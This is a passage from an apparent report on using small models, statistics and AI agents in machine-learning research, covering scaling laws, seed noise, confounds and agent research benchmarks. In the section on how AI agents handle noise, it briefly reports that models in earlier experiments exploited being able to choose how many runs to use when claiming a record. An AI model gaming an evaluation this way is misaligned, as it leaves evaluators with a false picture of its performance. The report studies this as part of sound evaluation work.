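### Extrapolating from small models

A proxy experiment avoids most of the wait by testing the idea on a small model. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Researchers usually increase both in proportion, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a hundredth of the compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

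To predict the loss of a large model, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training grows. A common form is

L = E + A/C^α,

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and E, A and α are numbers that fit the measurements. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word.

Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end with losses of 4.00, 3.50 and 3.20. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.50 and the next by 0.30, which is 0.6 times as much. If this pattern continues, the loss will be 3.02 at 1,000 units and 2.91 at 10,000, and it will never fall below E = 2.75.

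Suppose the third measurement was off by 0.02 and should have been 3.22. The same calculation then gives 3.06 at 1,000 units, 2.98 at 10,000 and an E of 2.86. The error grows to about 0.06 at 10,000 units and 0.11 in E. The sorted texts lowered the loss by only 0.03, so a long extrapolation could easily get the comparison with shuffled texts wrong.

Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in real data. They fitted separate scaling laws to different samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their values of E varied wildly.

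They also found that scaling laws hold for tiny models, which many researchers had doubted, but only after very thorough tuning. At each size, they trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and kept the best. With 4 configurations per size they saw no scaling law, with 64 they saw one that extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

Small models need so many attempts because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character (another measure of loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts at the larger size have about a 27% chance of all missing that range. At the smaller size, it takes 16 attempts to reduce the chance to the same level.

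Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on whether a Transformer should rescale its internal signals before or after each layer's main calculation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They used about as much compute as training a billion-parameter model five times. Rescaling before the calculation scaled better over the sizes they tested, which matches the field's answer. The extrapolation to larger sizes was less clear because it depended on E. Rescaling before stayed ahead if both designs had the same E, but rescaling after eventually won if each had its own. They preferred rescaling before, partly because the alternative was harder to tune. This was reasonable, but they already knew the accepted answer, and a researcher with a new question wouldn't.

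### Carrying settings over to a larger model

A researcher can try 256 configurations of a tiny model, but not of one that takes five days to train, so they need a rule for converting the small model's best settings into settings for the large one. One widely used rule is maximal update parameterization, or µP. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derive it from the requirement that each update to the weights should change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

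An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. AdamW changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, and the changes tend to reinforce one another, so the output of a neuron with n inputs changes by about n times the learning rate. µP compensates by dividing a layer's learning rate by sixteen if the layer becomes sixteen times wider. If 0.004 is best for a layer with 256 inputs, about 0.00025 should suit one with 4,096. Muon's learning rate depends on the ratio of outputs to inputs, so it doesn't need to change if both grow by the same factor.

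Mistakes in these settings matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.05 for the exponent α, which means a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. The sorted texts' 1% lower loss would then correspond to about a 20% change in compute, and a badly chosen learning rate could easily hide that improvement.

A dispute about optimizers shows how much depends on such settings. Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. At the smallest size, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the fastest optimizers to reach the same loss. At the largest size, it needed only 1.1 times as much, and a fitted scaling law predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues found a steady advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters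 when they scaled the settings using µP and a related rule, but the advantage quickly vanished when they scaled them incorrectly.

Qiu and colleagues suspect that poor scaling of hyperparameters explains most of the mixed results on new optimizers. Wen and colleagues did adjust their hyperparameters for model size, though they checked the adjustment with a full search only for AdamW. Later results make it seem less likely that new optimizers generally lose their advantage as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* reports that a Hyperball version of Muon was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though both used hand-chosen hyperparameters.

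The conversion rules are approximate. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), one version of µP failed to transfer the best learning rate to deeper networks. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) describes a case where Muon's best learning rate shifted with width, so wide models with transferred settings did noticeably worse than they could have. In another case, a similar shift did almost no harm because the loss barely depended on the exact learning rate.

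### Methods that need scale

Even with perfect settings, some methods would look unimpressive on small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the factor was about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and that an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2023 levels.

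The other changes they tested, such as better normalization, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. So small experiments may be quite reliable for most improvements but misleading for the few that matter most. The figure of 352 is much less certain than the measured ones, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

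Some methods may do harm at small scale but help at large scale. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every sixteenfold increase in compute. It would match the old design at 16 times the test's compute and be four times as efficient at 4,096 times. Researchers who ran only the small test would reject the new design, while tests at two well-separated sizes could at least reveal the trend. One of Owen's participants said in 2024 that some frontier work involved methods that had never worked on small models.

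A faulty scaling law can also misdirect the largest runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the earlier conclusion partly to the small size of the models used in the 2020 experiments. The two rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the 2022 rule is 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 compute levels.

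### Choosing data with small models

AI companies routinely use small models to choose training data. To find out how often this leads to the right choice, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Training the 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one, judged by average scores on ten question-answering tests.

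Comparing collections using models with 150 million parameters identified the right one in about 80% of pairs, with roughly 2% of the compute of the large models. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between the small models' results and the large models' results. By the formula in the section on predicting ideas, a researcher who chose whichever of the 25 collections scored best on the small models would get, on average, about 81% of the best collection's advantage.

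Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none made better decisions for the same compute. In principle a scaling law has an advantage because it can predict that one collection will overtake another, and such overtaking was common. Presumably extrapolation errors canceled out this advantage.

Small-model comparisons usually use the same hyperparameters for every data collection. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider this a mistake. A company will tune its large model to whatever data it chooses, so it needs to know which collection is best after tuning. In one of their tests, a collection gave better results than a version of itself with fewer duplicates when the learning rate was the same for both, but gave worse results when that rate was slightly higher.

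The ranking of two training datasets can reverse when the learning rate changes, as a simplified calculation for a single update shows. With learning rate η, the update lowers the loss by about aη − bη²/2, where a measures how well the update points toward a lower loss and b measures how strongly it overshoots. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 4. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more, by 0.0095 compared with 0.0078 for B. At η = 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.06 compared with 0.05 for A.

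Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a tiny learning rate, at which overshooting hardly matters. The small models then learn very little, but they are only used to rank the data. Wang and colleagues tested 23 data collections on a model with 125 million parameters and on a tuned model with 1 billion. When the small model's learning rate was at least 30 times lower than usual, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.95. Magnusson and colleagues used preset hyperparameters at every size, so their 80% figure doesn't directly measure how well small models predict the best data for a tuned large one.

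Test scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tests from earlier work and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. If every small model scores at chance level on a test, comparing their scores is uninformative. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that changing the texts used to measure loss could change which of two training datasets seemed better.

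Part of the problem comes from counting only right and wrong answers. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, choices of data based on small models improved from near chance to about 80% correct for two programming tests. This did not help with two mathematics tests.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues avoid relying on test scores by keeping the training data fixed, because models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss. Researchers can therefore use loss alone to judge a change to a model's design, but not a change to its data. Loss alone is probably also enough to judge the effect of sorting the training texts, since sorting changes only their order.

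### What researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute grew at its usual rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of runs.

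The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how much faster its experiments would have run if the copies had used smaller models wherever possible.

| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Speedup of experiments from using smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
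| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 15% to 20% |

If everything except waiting became 30 times faster, an overall speedup of 1.5 would mean that waiting took up about two-thirds of the original project, and an overall speedup of 10 would mean it took up about 7%. Views on small experiments may explain part of this gap, since the researchers who expected them to help most also expected large overall speedups. Five people from the interviewers' own networks are too few to settle the matter, but their answers help show where researchers disagree.

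They agreed more about where faster coding would help. Small experiments would gain the most because they often take longer to code than to run. Large runs lose little time to bugs because researchers usually test the code at small scale first. But one researcher warned that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

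Three of the eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 also thought that limited compute could hold back automation. They pointed out that AI agents need compute themselves, and that companies might prefer to use it for experiments.

Researcher 1's figure of 5% looks low for routine changes, given later evidence that well-tuned small models rank many options correctly. Researcher 3's tenfold speedup seems too optimistic for a project meant to find the next Transformer.

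### Physical limits, money and prediction

In the twelve-step project, spending more money could remove most of the remaining wait. If the researcher moves each run from eight GPUs to 32, and the 32 lose a fifth of their time to communication, a run takes 1.6 days instead of five. With fast coding, the project then takes about 22 days instead of 64 and uses 25% more GPU-hours. The physical limit is much lower, at 3.5 days in total for the twelve runs if each adjustment takes half a second.

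A company's largest runs leave less room for this, because they may already use all its suitable chips. More money can still help, but only after somebody has made more chips and built the data centers to house them.

Better prediction reduces the number of runs. If the researcher could correctly skip four of the twelve, the project on 32 GPUs would take 15 days. Skipping the wrong runs is a particular danger with methods that work well only at large scale, because a researcher who rejects one after a small test never sees the large run that would have shown the mistake. A company can find out how often this happens only by using some of its compute for large runs of ideas that did badly in small ones.

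## Telling a real effect from noise and confounds

In the first comparison, the average loss was 3.05 without sorting the texts and 3.02 with sorting. Sorting may have caused the gap of 0.03. The gap may instead be seed noise, which is the variation between runs with different seeds. It may also come from a confound, which is a difference between the two sets of runs other than the idea under test. For example, the sorting program might drop every text it can't score, so that the sorted model trains on cleaner text.

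### Where the variation comes from

The seed usually sets both the starting parameters and the data order, and varying either one changes the final loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter language model five times for each type of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had contributed independently, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Training probably amplifies any small disturbance, so either source alone produces most of the spread.

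Hardware adds a little more variation. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and because it rounds each intermediate sum, the totals differ slightly. Two runs with the same seed can therefore end with different losses. Better software can remove some of this variation. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a toolkit for training simulated robots with a deterministic simulator. The learning curves coincided across five runs with the same seed but still varied widely across five runs with different seeds.

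The test itself is another source of noise. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest used to test reasoning, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine trained models 20 times each and saw AIME scores vary by up to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations. This reduces the randomness from the model's answers, but not the error from using only 30 questions.

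*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared sources of variance in results on five tasks, repeating the training 200 times for each source. The choice of examples in the data caused the most variance. The starting parameters usually caused less than half as much, and randomness in an automatic hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting parameters. A researcher who changes only the seed therefore measures only part of the noise.

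### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same design, δ the true difference between two designs, and n the number of runs in each arm (each side of the comparison). The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between two averages has one of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, the researcher accepts a difference only if it is larger than 1.96 times that amount. For an 80% chance of passing, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 times that amount higher, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

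n ≈ 16(σ/δ)².

The unrounded constant is 15.7. The table uses the 192 GPU-hours per run of the sorted-text project.

| True difference | Runs per arm | GPU-hours for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 1,536 |
| σ | 16 | 6,144 |
| σ/2 | 63 | 24,192 |
| σ/4 | 251 | 96,384 |

Halving the difference an experiment must detect roughly quadruples the number of seeds it needs, and therefore the compute. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, one measure of how unequally a system treats accents had a standard deviation of 1.219 across seeds. Detecting a difference of 1.0 would take 24 seeds per system, and detecting 0.5 would take 94, which the researchers describe as "more than anyone will train".

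The same formula gives the number of questions a test needs. For a single question, σ is about 0.47 when a model is right a third of the time, so distinguishing 30% accuracy from 35% takes about 1,400 questions. A contest with 30 questions a year would take about 46 years to produce that many. Fewer are needed if both models answer the same questions, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones.

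If the seed noise σ in the sorted-text project is 0.008, as in the 300-million-parameter model, the gap of 0.03 is nearly four times σ and three runs per arm are plenty, but if σ is 0.03, three are far too few. The researcher doesn't know σ and can't estimate it well from six runs. Even with both arms pooled, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

Some statistical tests cannot reach the 5% level with so few runs. If the researcher ranks the six runs by loss, the sorted arm can occupy 20 possible sets of three ranks, and two of those separate the arms completely. Complete separation would therefore happen by chance 10% of the time, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out for its own three runs per arm. Tests that assume a normal distribution can reach the 5% level, but they depend on that assumption.

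Researchers have often drawn conclusions from very few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.0016. That figure is probably too small, because the test covered whole learning curves, and successive points on a curve are not independent. Still, a researcher who had changed a line of code between the two groups would surely have credited the change for the difference. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

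Bouthillier and colleagues estimated how often such habits lead to mistakes. The average published improvement in their data was about 2σ. They simulated a researcher who runs each method once and accepts the new one if it wins by that much. This researcher wrongly accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were better.

If each method's score has a standard deviation of σ across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. A new method that is no better than the baseline will therefore beat it by more than 2σ about 8% of the time. If the new method is truly better by σ, the measured gap exceeds 2σ only 24% of the time, and a researcher who reports such a gap overstates the improvement by at least a factor of two.

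### Sharing seeds between arms

Researchers can learn more from each run by using the same seeds in both arms and comparing the results pair by pair. A seed that happens to help one design may then help the other too, and the luck cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two results in a pair, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where independent runs would give 2σ². The number of runs falls in proportion:

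n ≈ 16(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)².

If the effect is half the standard deviation between runs (δ = σ/2) and the results of runs that share a seed have correlation ρ = 0.8, sharing seeds cuts the number of runs needed per arm from 63 to 13. If ρ = 0, sharing seeds has no benefit.

The correlation depends on what the researcher changed. Two runs with slightly different learning rates may stay closely matched. Sorting changes the order of the whole collection, so the two arms can share starting parameters but not data order, and training may amplify that difference until the shared start does little to keep their results similar. The researcher can estimate ρ roughly from the first few pairs, then decide how many more to run.

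### The best of many runs

Suppose the researcher tries 20 changes that all do nothing, with one run each, and keeps the best. If the losses are normally distributed, the best of the 20 runs will be 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean on average. With a standard deviation of 0.016, that change would seem to lower the loss by 0.03, as much as sorting the texts did. The best of a hundred would look 2.5 standard deviations better. AI agents make this error easier to commit because they make it easy to try a hundred changes.

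If 20 useless changes are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Testing each at 0.25% keeps the overall risk near 5%, but raises the runs per arm from 16 to about 30 when δ = σ. It usually takes less compute to use the first runs only to pick a winner, then run the winner and the original design again with new seeds. If the winner was just lucky, its advantage should disappear in the new runs.

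People have also selected lucky runs on purpose. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports that several well-known codebases contained a search for the best random seed. Henderson and colleagues add that it was not uncommon to report only the best few of several trials.

Selection does more damage when each new idea builds on the last result. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a program that classifies forest land. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and the researchers used a fixed set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples to decide which to keep. They then checked every accepted change on 50,000 other examples. Under the simplest rule, which keeps the best proposal if it beats the current program, 75 of about 390 accepted changes (about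 19%) brought no improvement on the new examples. Under the worst rule, the share was 20.7%.

Ordinary corrections for repeated testing assume that earlier results on the same examples did not influence the design of later candidates. Sun and colleagues' method tells the model whether it accepted a change but not the score, and sets a threshold strict enough for every possible history of acceptances. It accepted no false changes, but its final programs were no better than those produced under the simplest rule. With 2,000 examples, they improved on the starting program by 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 under the simplest rule. In this experiment, false changes mostly did little harm to the final program, though someone who wanted to know which changes worked would have drawn many wrong conclusions.

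### Confounds

Extra runs reduce noise but do not remove a confound. If the sorting program also drops bad texts, 63 runs per arm will give a precise estimate of the combined effect of sorting and dropping texts, rather than the effect of sorting alone.

Unequal tuning is a common confound. If a researcher spends a week tuning the new method but runs the old one with its default settings, the comparison partly measures the effect of the tuning. Settings can matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues found that one algorithm scored 2,790 on a hopping-robot task with a small network and 61 with a larger one. Equal settings can also be unfair, as they probably were in the tests of Transformer variants. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares models for recordings of brain activity under one shared training schedule. Choosing the learning rate separately for each model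 would have raised the measured gain by 0.031 on average, but the change ranged from −0.019 to +0.148, enough to reorder some models. Repeating a comparison with other settings can rule out this explanation. In the same study, one model did much worse after pretraining, by 0.290, and it still did worse when the researchers tried three other shared learning rates.

Different implementations of the same algorithm can also give different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of one algorithm with the same hyperparameters, and their average scores on the running robot were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher could make a new method look better or worse by choosing which implementation to compare it with. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated one model on five computing clusters and found that its AIME score also depended on the machines, varying by up to 8%.

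A test is contaminated if its questions were in the training data. An auditor can check for this by comparing a model's score on the original questions with its score on reworded ones, since a model that memorized the originals should do worse on the new wording. *CleanScore* (2026) checked this method by deliberately training models on questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The models' scores also rose by 0.125 to 0.260 on rewordings they had never seen, so the comparison would miss roughly half of the leak's effect or more.

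Bugs are the hardest confound to separate from the idea being tested, because a good idea implemented with a bug can give the same poor results as a bad idea. Enam argues in *Why is machine learning 'hard'?* that machine learning is fundamentally a hard debugging problem. In ordinary programming, the fault is in either the algorithm or its implementation. In machine learning, it may also be in the data or in the model, which may not be able to represent the answer. With ten possible faults of each type, an ordinary program has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations, and a machine learning project has 10⁴ = 10,000.

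The count overstates the work, since a programmer who can check each part separately needs only about 40 checks. But the parts are difficult to isolate when the main symptom is a disappointing loss. Enam notes that it also often takes tens of hours or days to find out whether a fix worked, so people try several fixes at once.

In one of Enam's early projects, the loss kept falling and then jumping back up at regular intervals because the program wasn't shuffling the examples properly, though it looked like a fault in the data. The researcher with the sorted texts could easily misread the same pattern, because they turned off shuffling deliberately. A jump in the loss could be an expected effect of harder texts, a sign that sorting doesn't work, or a bug in the sorting code.

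A sensible measurement can also mislead for a long time. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a model whose training reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. In another case, an apparent limit on training with low-precision numbers turned out to come from an implementation detail.

### What recent audits have found

These problems persist in language model research. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several small models that reportedly reasoned better after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the improvements fell within the range of scores the original model got with different seeds. Reinforcement learning on other starting models brought real gains, though often smaller than those from training on worked examples. Many of the reinforcement-learning models also did much worse on AIME 2025, a sign that researchers had tuned them to the older questions.

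The EEG study found a similar pattern in another type of model. Pretraining seemed to help in 23 of 30 comparisons, but the gain was more than twice the seed noise in only five. Many of the other 18 gains may still be real but too small to confirm individually with so few runs, since 23 positive results out of 30 would be rather unlikely if pretraining never helped.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines studies in which a model trains on its own answers. Researchers often judge such training by counting the problems the model starts solving (gains) and stops solving (losses). Xu and colleagues gave a model the same 200 problems twice, without training it in between and with random sampling turned off, and counted nine apparent losses and six apparent gains. When they estimated its success rate on each problem from 128 answers, only one loss and no gains remained.

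Most of the false changes came from servers processing requests in batches, which affects rounding. In a separate check, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when the server handled 64 requests at once, and four changed when it handled one at a time. Xu and colleagues found six other errors that could reverse a conclusion. For example, a fixed limit on answer length made the most effective training method look the most destructive. With another method, the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training seeds, so a single run could have shown either a net gain or a net loss.

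The controls for all seven errors cost about $400, of which $282 paid for additional training seeds. They also let Xu and colleagues find a real effect. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, while training on the original model's own answers improved results on at most two.

A single failed run can be just as misleading. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer screen, one training run scored almost zero on a clicking task, which looked like a limit of the method. Five runs then gave success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. Results for coding agents are less noisy, but the reported improvements are also small, typically 1% to 3%. *SERA* (2026), which covers 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each, concludes that many of these gains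 are within one standard deviation of the noise.

### How AI agents handle noise

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, shows what agents do when progress depends on small, noisy differences. The company gave 18 models a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Each of the 153 attempts had eight GPUs and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than a week. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, Opus 5 to 2,920 and Kimi K3 to 2,930.

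To claim a record, an agent had to train its program on eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. The margin of 0.00141 keeps the chance of passing by luck near one in a thousand, which implies seed noise of about 0.0013. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because models in earlier experiments had exploited being able to choose it.

The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself, and these attempts were concentrated at the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating a program with the same seed changes the loss slightly, a fact Prime Intellect had deliberately left out. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several agents began comparing programs on a shared seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same compute.

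Almost all the models proposed similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of ideas after one seed, or treated their own crashes as evidence that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique to its own scaling bugs. Stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds and used all eight only when the result seemed likely to hold. They also retested old failures after other parts of the program had changed, and one late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

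Weaker models also discarded gains that were individually too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose ten changes each help by σ/2 and their effects add up. Testing them one at a time would take 63 runs per arm for each change, but together they help by 5σ, which a few runs can confirm. An agent that keeps weak but promising changes and tests them together can therefore make progress that a strict test of each change would prevent. It still has to remove changes one by one later, as the stronger models did, because the set can help overall even if it includes a harmful change.

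The study's own results are noisy. Two attempts by the same model with the same software ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts and continued the most promising one, so its ranking compares lucky attempts with each other. If 54 steps is the average gap, the best of three attempts would look about 40 steps better than a typical one. The ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could therefore easily be luck, but Fable 5's 194-step lead over Opus 5 is much harder to explain that way. It is also unclear whether measuring the noise caused good results or whether better models tend both to measure noise and to do well.

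In TasteVal, the test of choosing experiments on a fixed compute budget, people were more careful about noise than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed transcripts and found that the experts with the strongest attempts measured the spread between runs in their first experiment, then ignored any later single-run improvement smaller than that spread. They judge the models, including Fable 5.1, which repeated few runs, worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant. An agent that both chose the experiments and wrote the code was also slightly more likely to chase random changes in the validation score.

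Fable 5.1 nevertheless did about as well as the best experts on those tasks, or better. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise, and with only 40 GPU-hours, each repeat uses compute that could test a new idea. If most useful changes are several times larger than σ, a researcher can skip most repeats and rarely go wrong. Skipping repeats would work badly in the speedrun, where agents often had to distinguish changes about as small as the noise.

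### What tools can fix

People skip much of this work because it is tedious, but software can do it every time. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent that must measure the seed noise before it credits any change with an improvement. The agent then reruns the best few candidates on seeds not used to choose them.

Fixing the analysis in advance also prevents a researcher from choosing whichever analysis looks best. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) tuned its new method and the ordinary networks by the same rule on the same five seeds. It then froze the chosen settings and ran each comparison once, on five seeds that no tuning run had used.

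Researchers who follow such rules can find that their own method doesn't help. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) tests a method for training a program to play a Chinese card game. The first five seeds gave mixed results. The researchers then registered their criteria, ran five more seeds, and found no improvement on any of them. The effect averaged −0.056 on the new seeds, with a 95% interval from −0.083 to −0.030. Across all ten seeds it averaged −0.030, with an interval that included zero. The method may therefore be useless rather than harmful, and even a clear result from five seeds can weaken when combined with results from others.

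Matched tuning takes more compute because the full procedure repeats the hyperparameter search for every measurement. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 such measurements. Tuning once and reusing the settings took 21 hours, but all 100 results then depended on how lucky that one search was. If this gives the results a correlation of 0.1 with one another, their average can never be more precise than the average of ten independent results, however many are run. Varying the seeds, data order and train-test split together lowers the correlation without adding runs, and probably gives the most benefit for its compute of these remedies.

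No tool removes the need to repeat training runs. If one run takes a million GPU-hours, 16 runs for each of two arms take 32 million, and few companies would use that much compute to check a single change. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) calls it prohibitive to repeat every design at every size, so it uses three seeds at one small size only. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports three seeds for most models with up to 3.1 billion parameters and describes such repetition as uncommon for comparisons at that scale.

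The problem may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because seed noise can shrink as models grow. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding scores varied between seeds by about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for models with 7 billion parameters, and by at most about 0.5 for models with 32 billion. Loss is also less noisy than most test scores. In the orthogonality study's longest comparison, three seeds were enough to rule out an improvement in loss larger than 0.0003. But researchers who measure noise only on small models have to assume it doesn't grow with model size. Large runs also occasionally fail outright. In the same study, one of three runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning its loss grew out of control. A team that ran only that seed might have concluded that the method doesn't work at that size.

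A tool also can't check for a confound that nobody has thought of, but a good control run catches some. In the sorted-text project, the researcher can pass the collection through the scoring program, shuffle the result, and train on that. If this model also reaches 3.02, sorting didn't cause the gain, and the researcher knows to look at what the program did to the texts. The control works even if the researcher never suspected that the program was dropping texts. It can't reveal a confound that comes with the sorting itself, such as the hard texts arriving when the learning rate is low. Another group that rebuilds the experiment from its description may expose other mistakes, because it will probably make different ones.

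## Handing an AI agent a whole research project

In a whole project, a mistake at one step carries over to the next. Suppose a project requires ten decisions, an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If nothing reveals the mistakes, the project succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a reliable score lets the agent notice and correct 80% of its mistakes, the project succeeds 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), although the agent's judgment is no better.

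This is probably one reason agents do so much better on some projects than on others. In a metric-defined task, such as finding the order of texts that gives the lowest loss, someone has chosen the measure of success in advance and a computer calculates it. In an open-ended task, the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. To find out whether a small model could learn as much from less text, for example, the researcher has to decide what "as much" means, which models and texts to try, and when the evidence is good enough.

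### Speeding up training code

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a single agent repeatedly edits the program that trains a small language model, changing the network's design and hyperparameters. A fixed measurement on held-out data shows whether each change helped. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this automates only the coding and the experiments. A person has already chosen the problem and the measurement.

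Anthropic runs a similar test whenever it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

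A 52-fold speedup means that about 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Training code that engineers have already tuned has far less avoidable running time, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup. The comparison between the two models is more informative because both did the same task.

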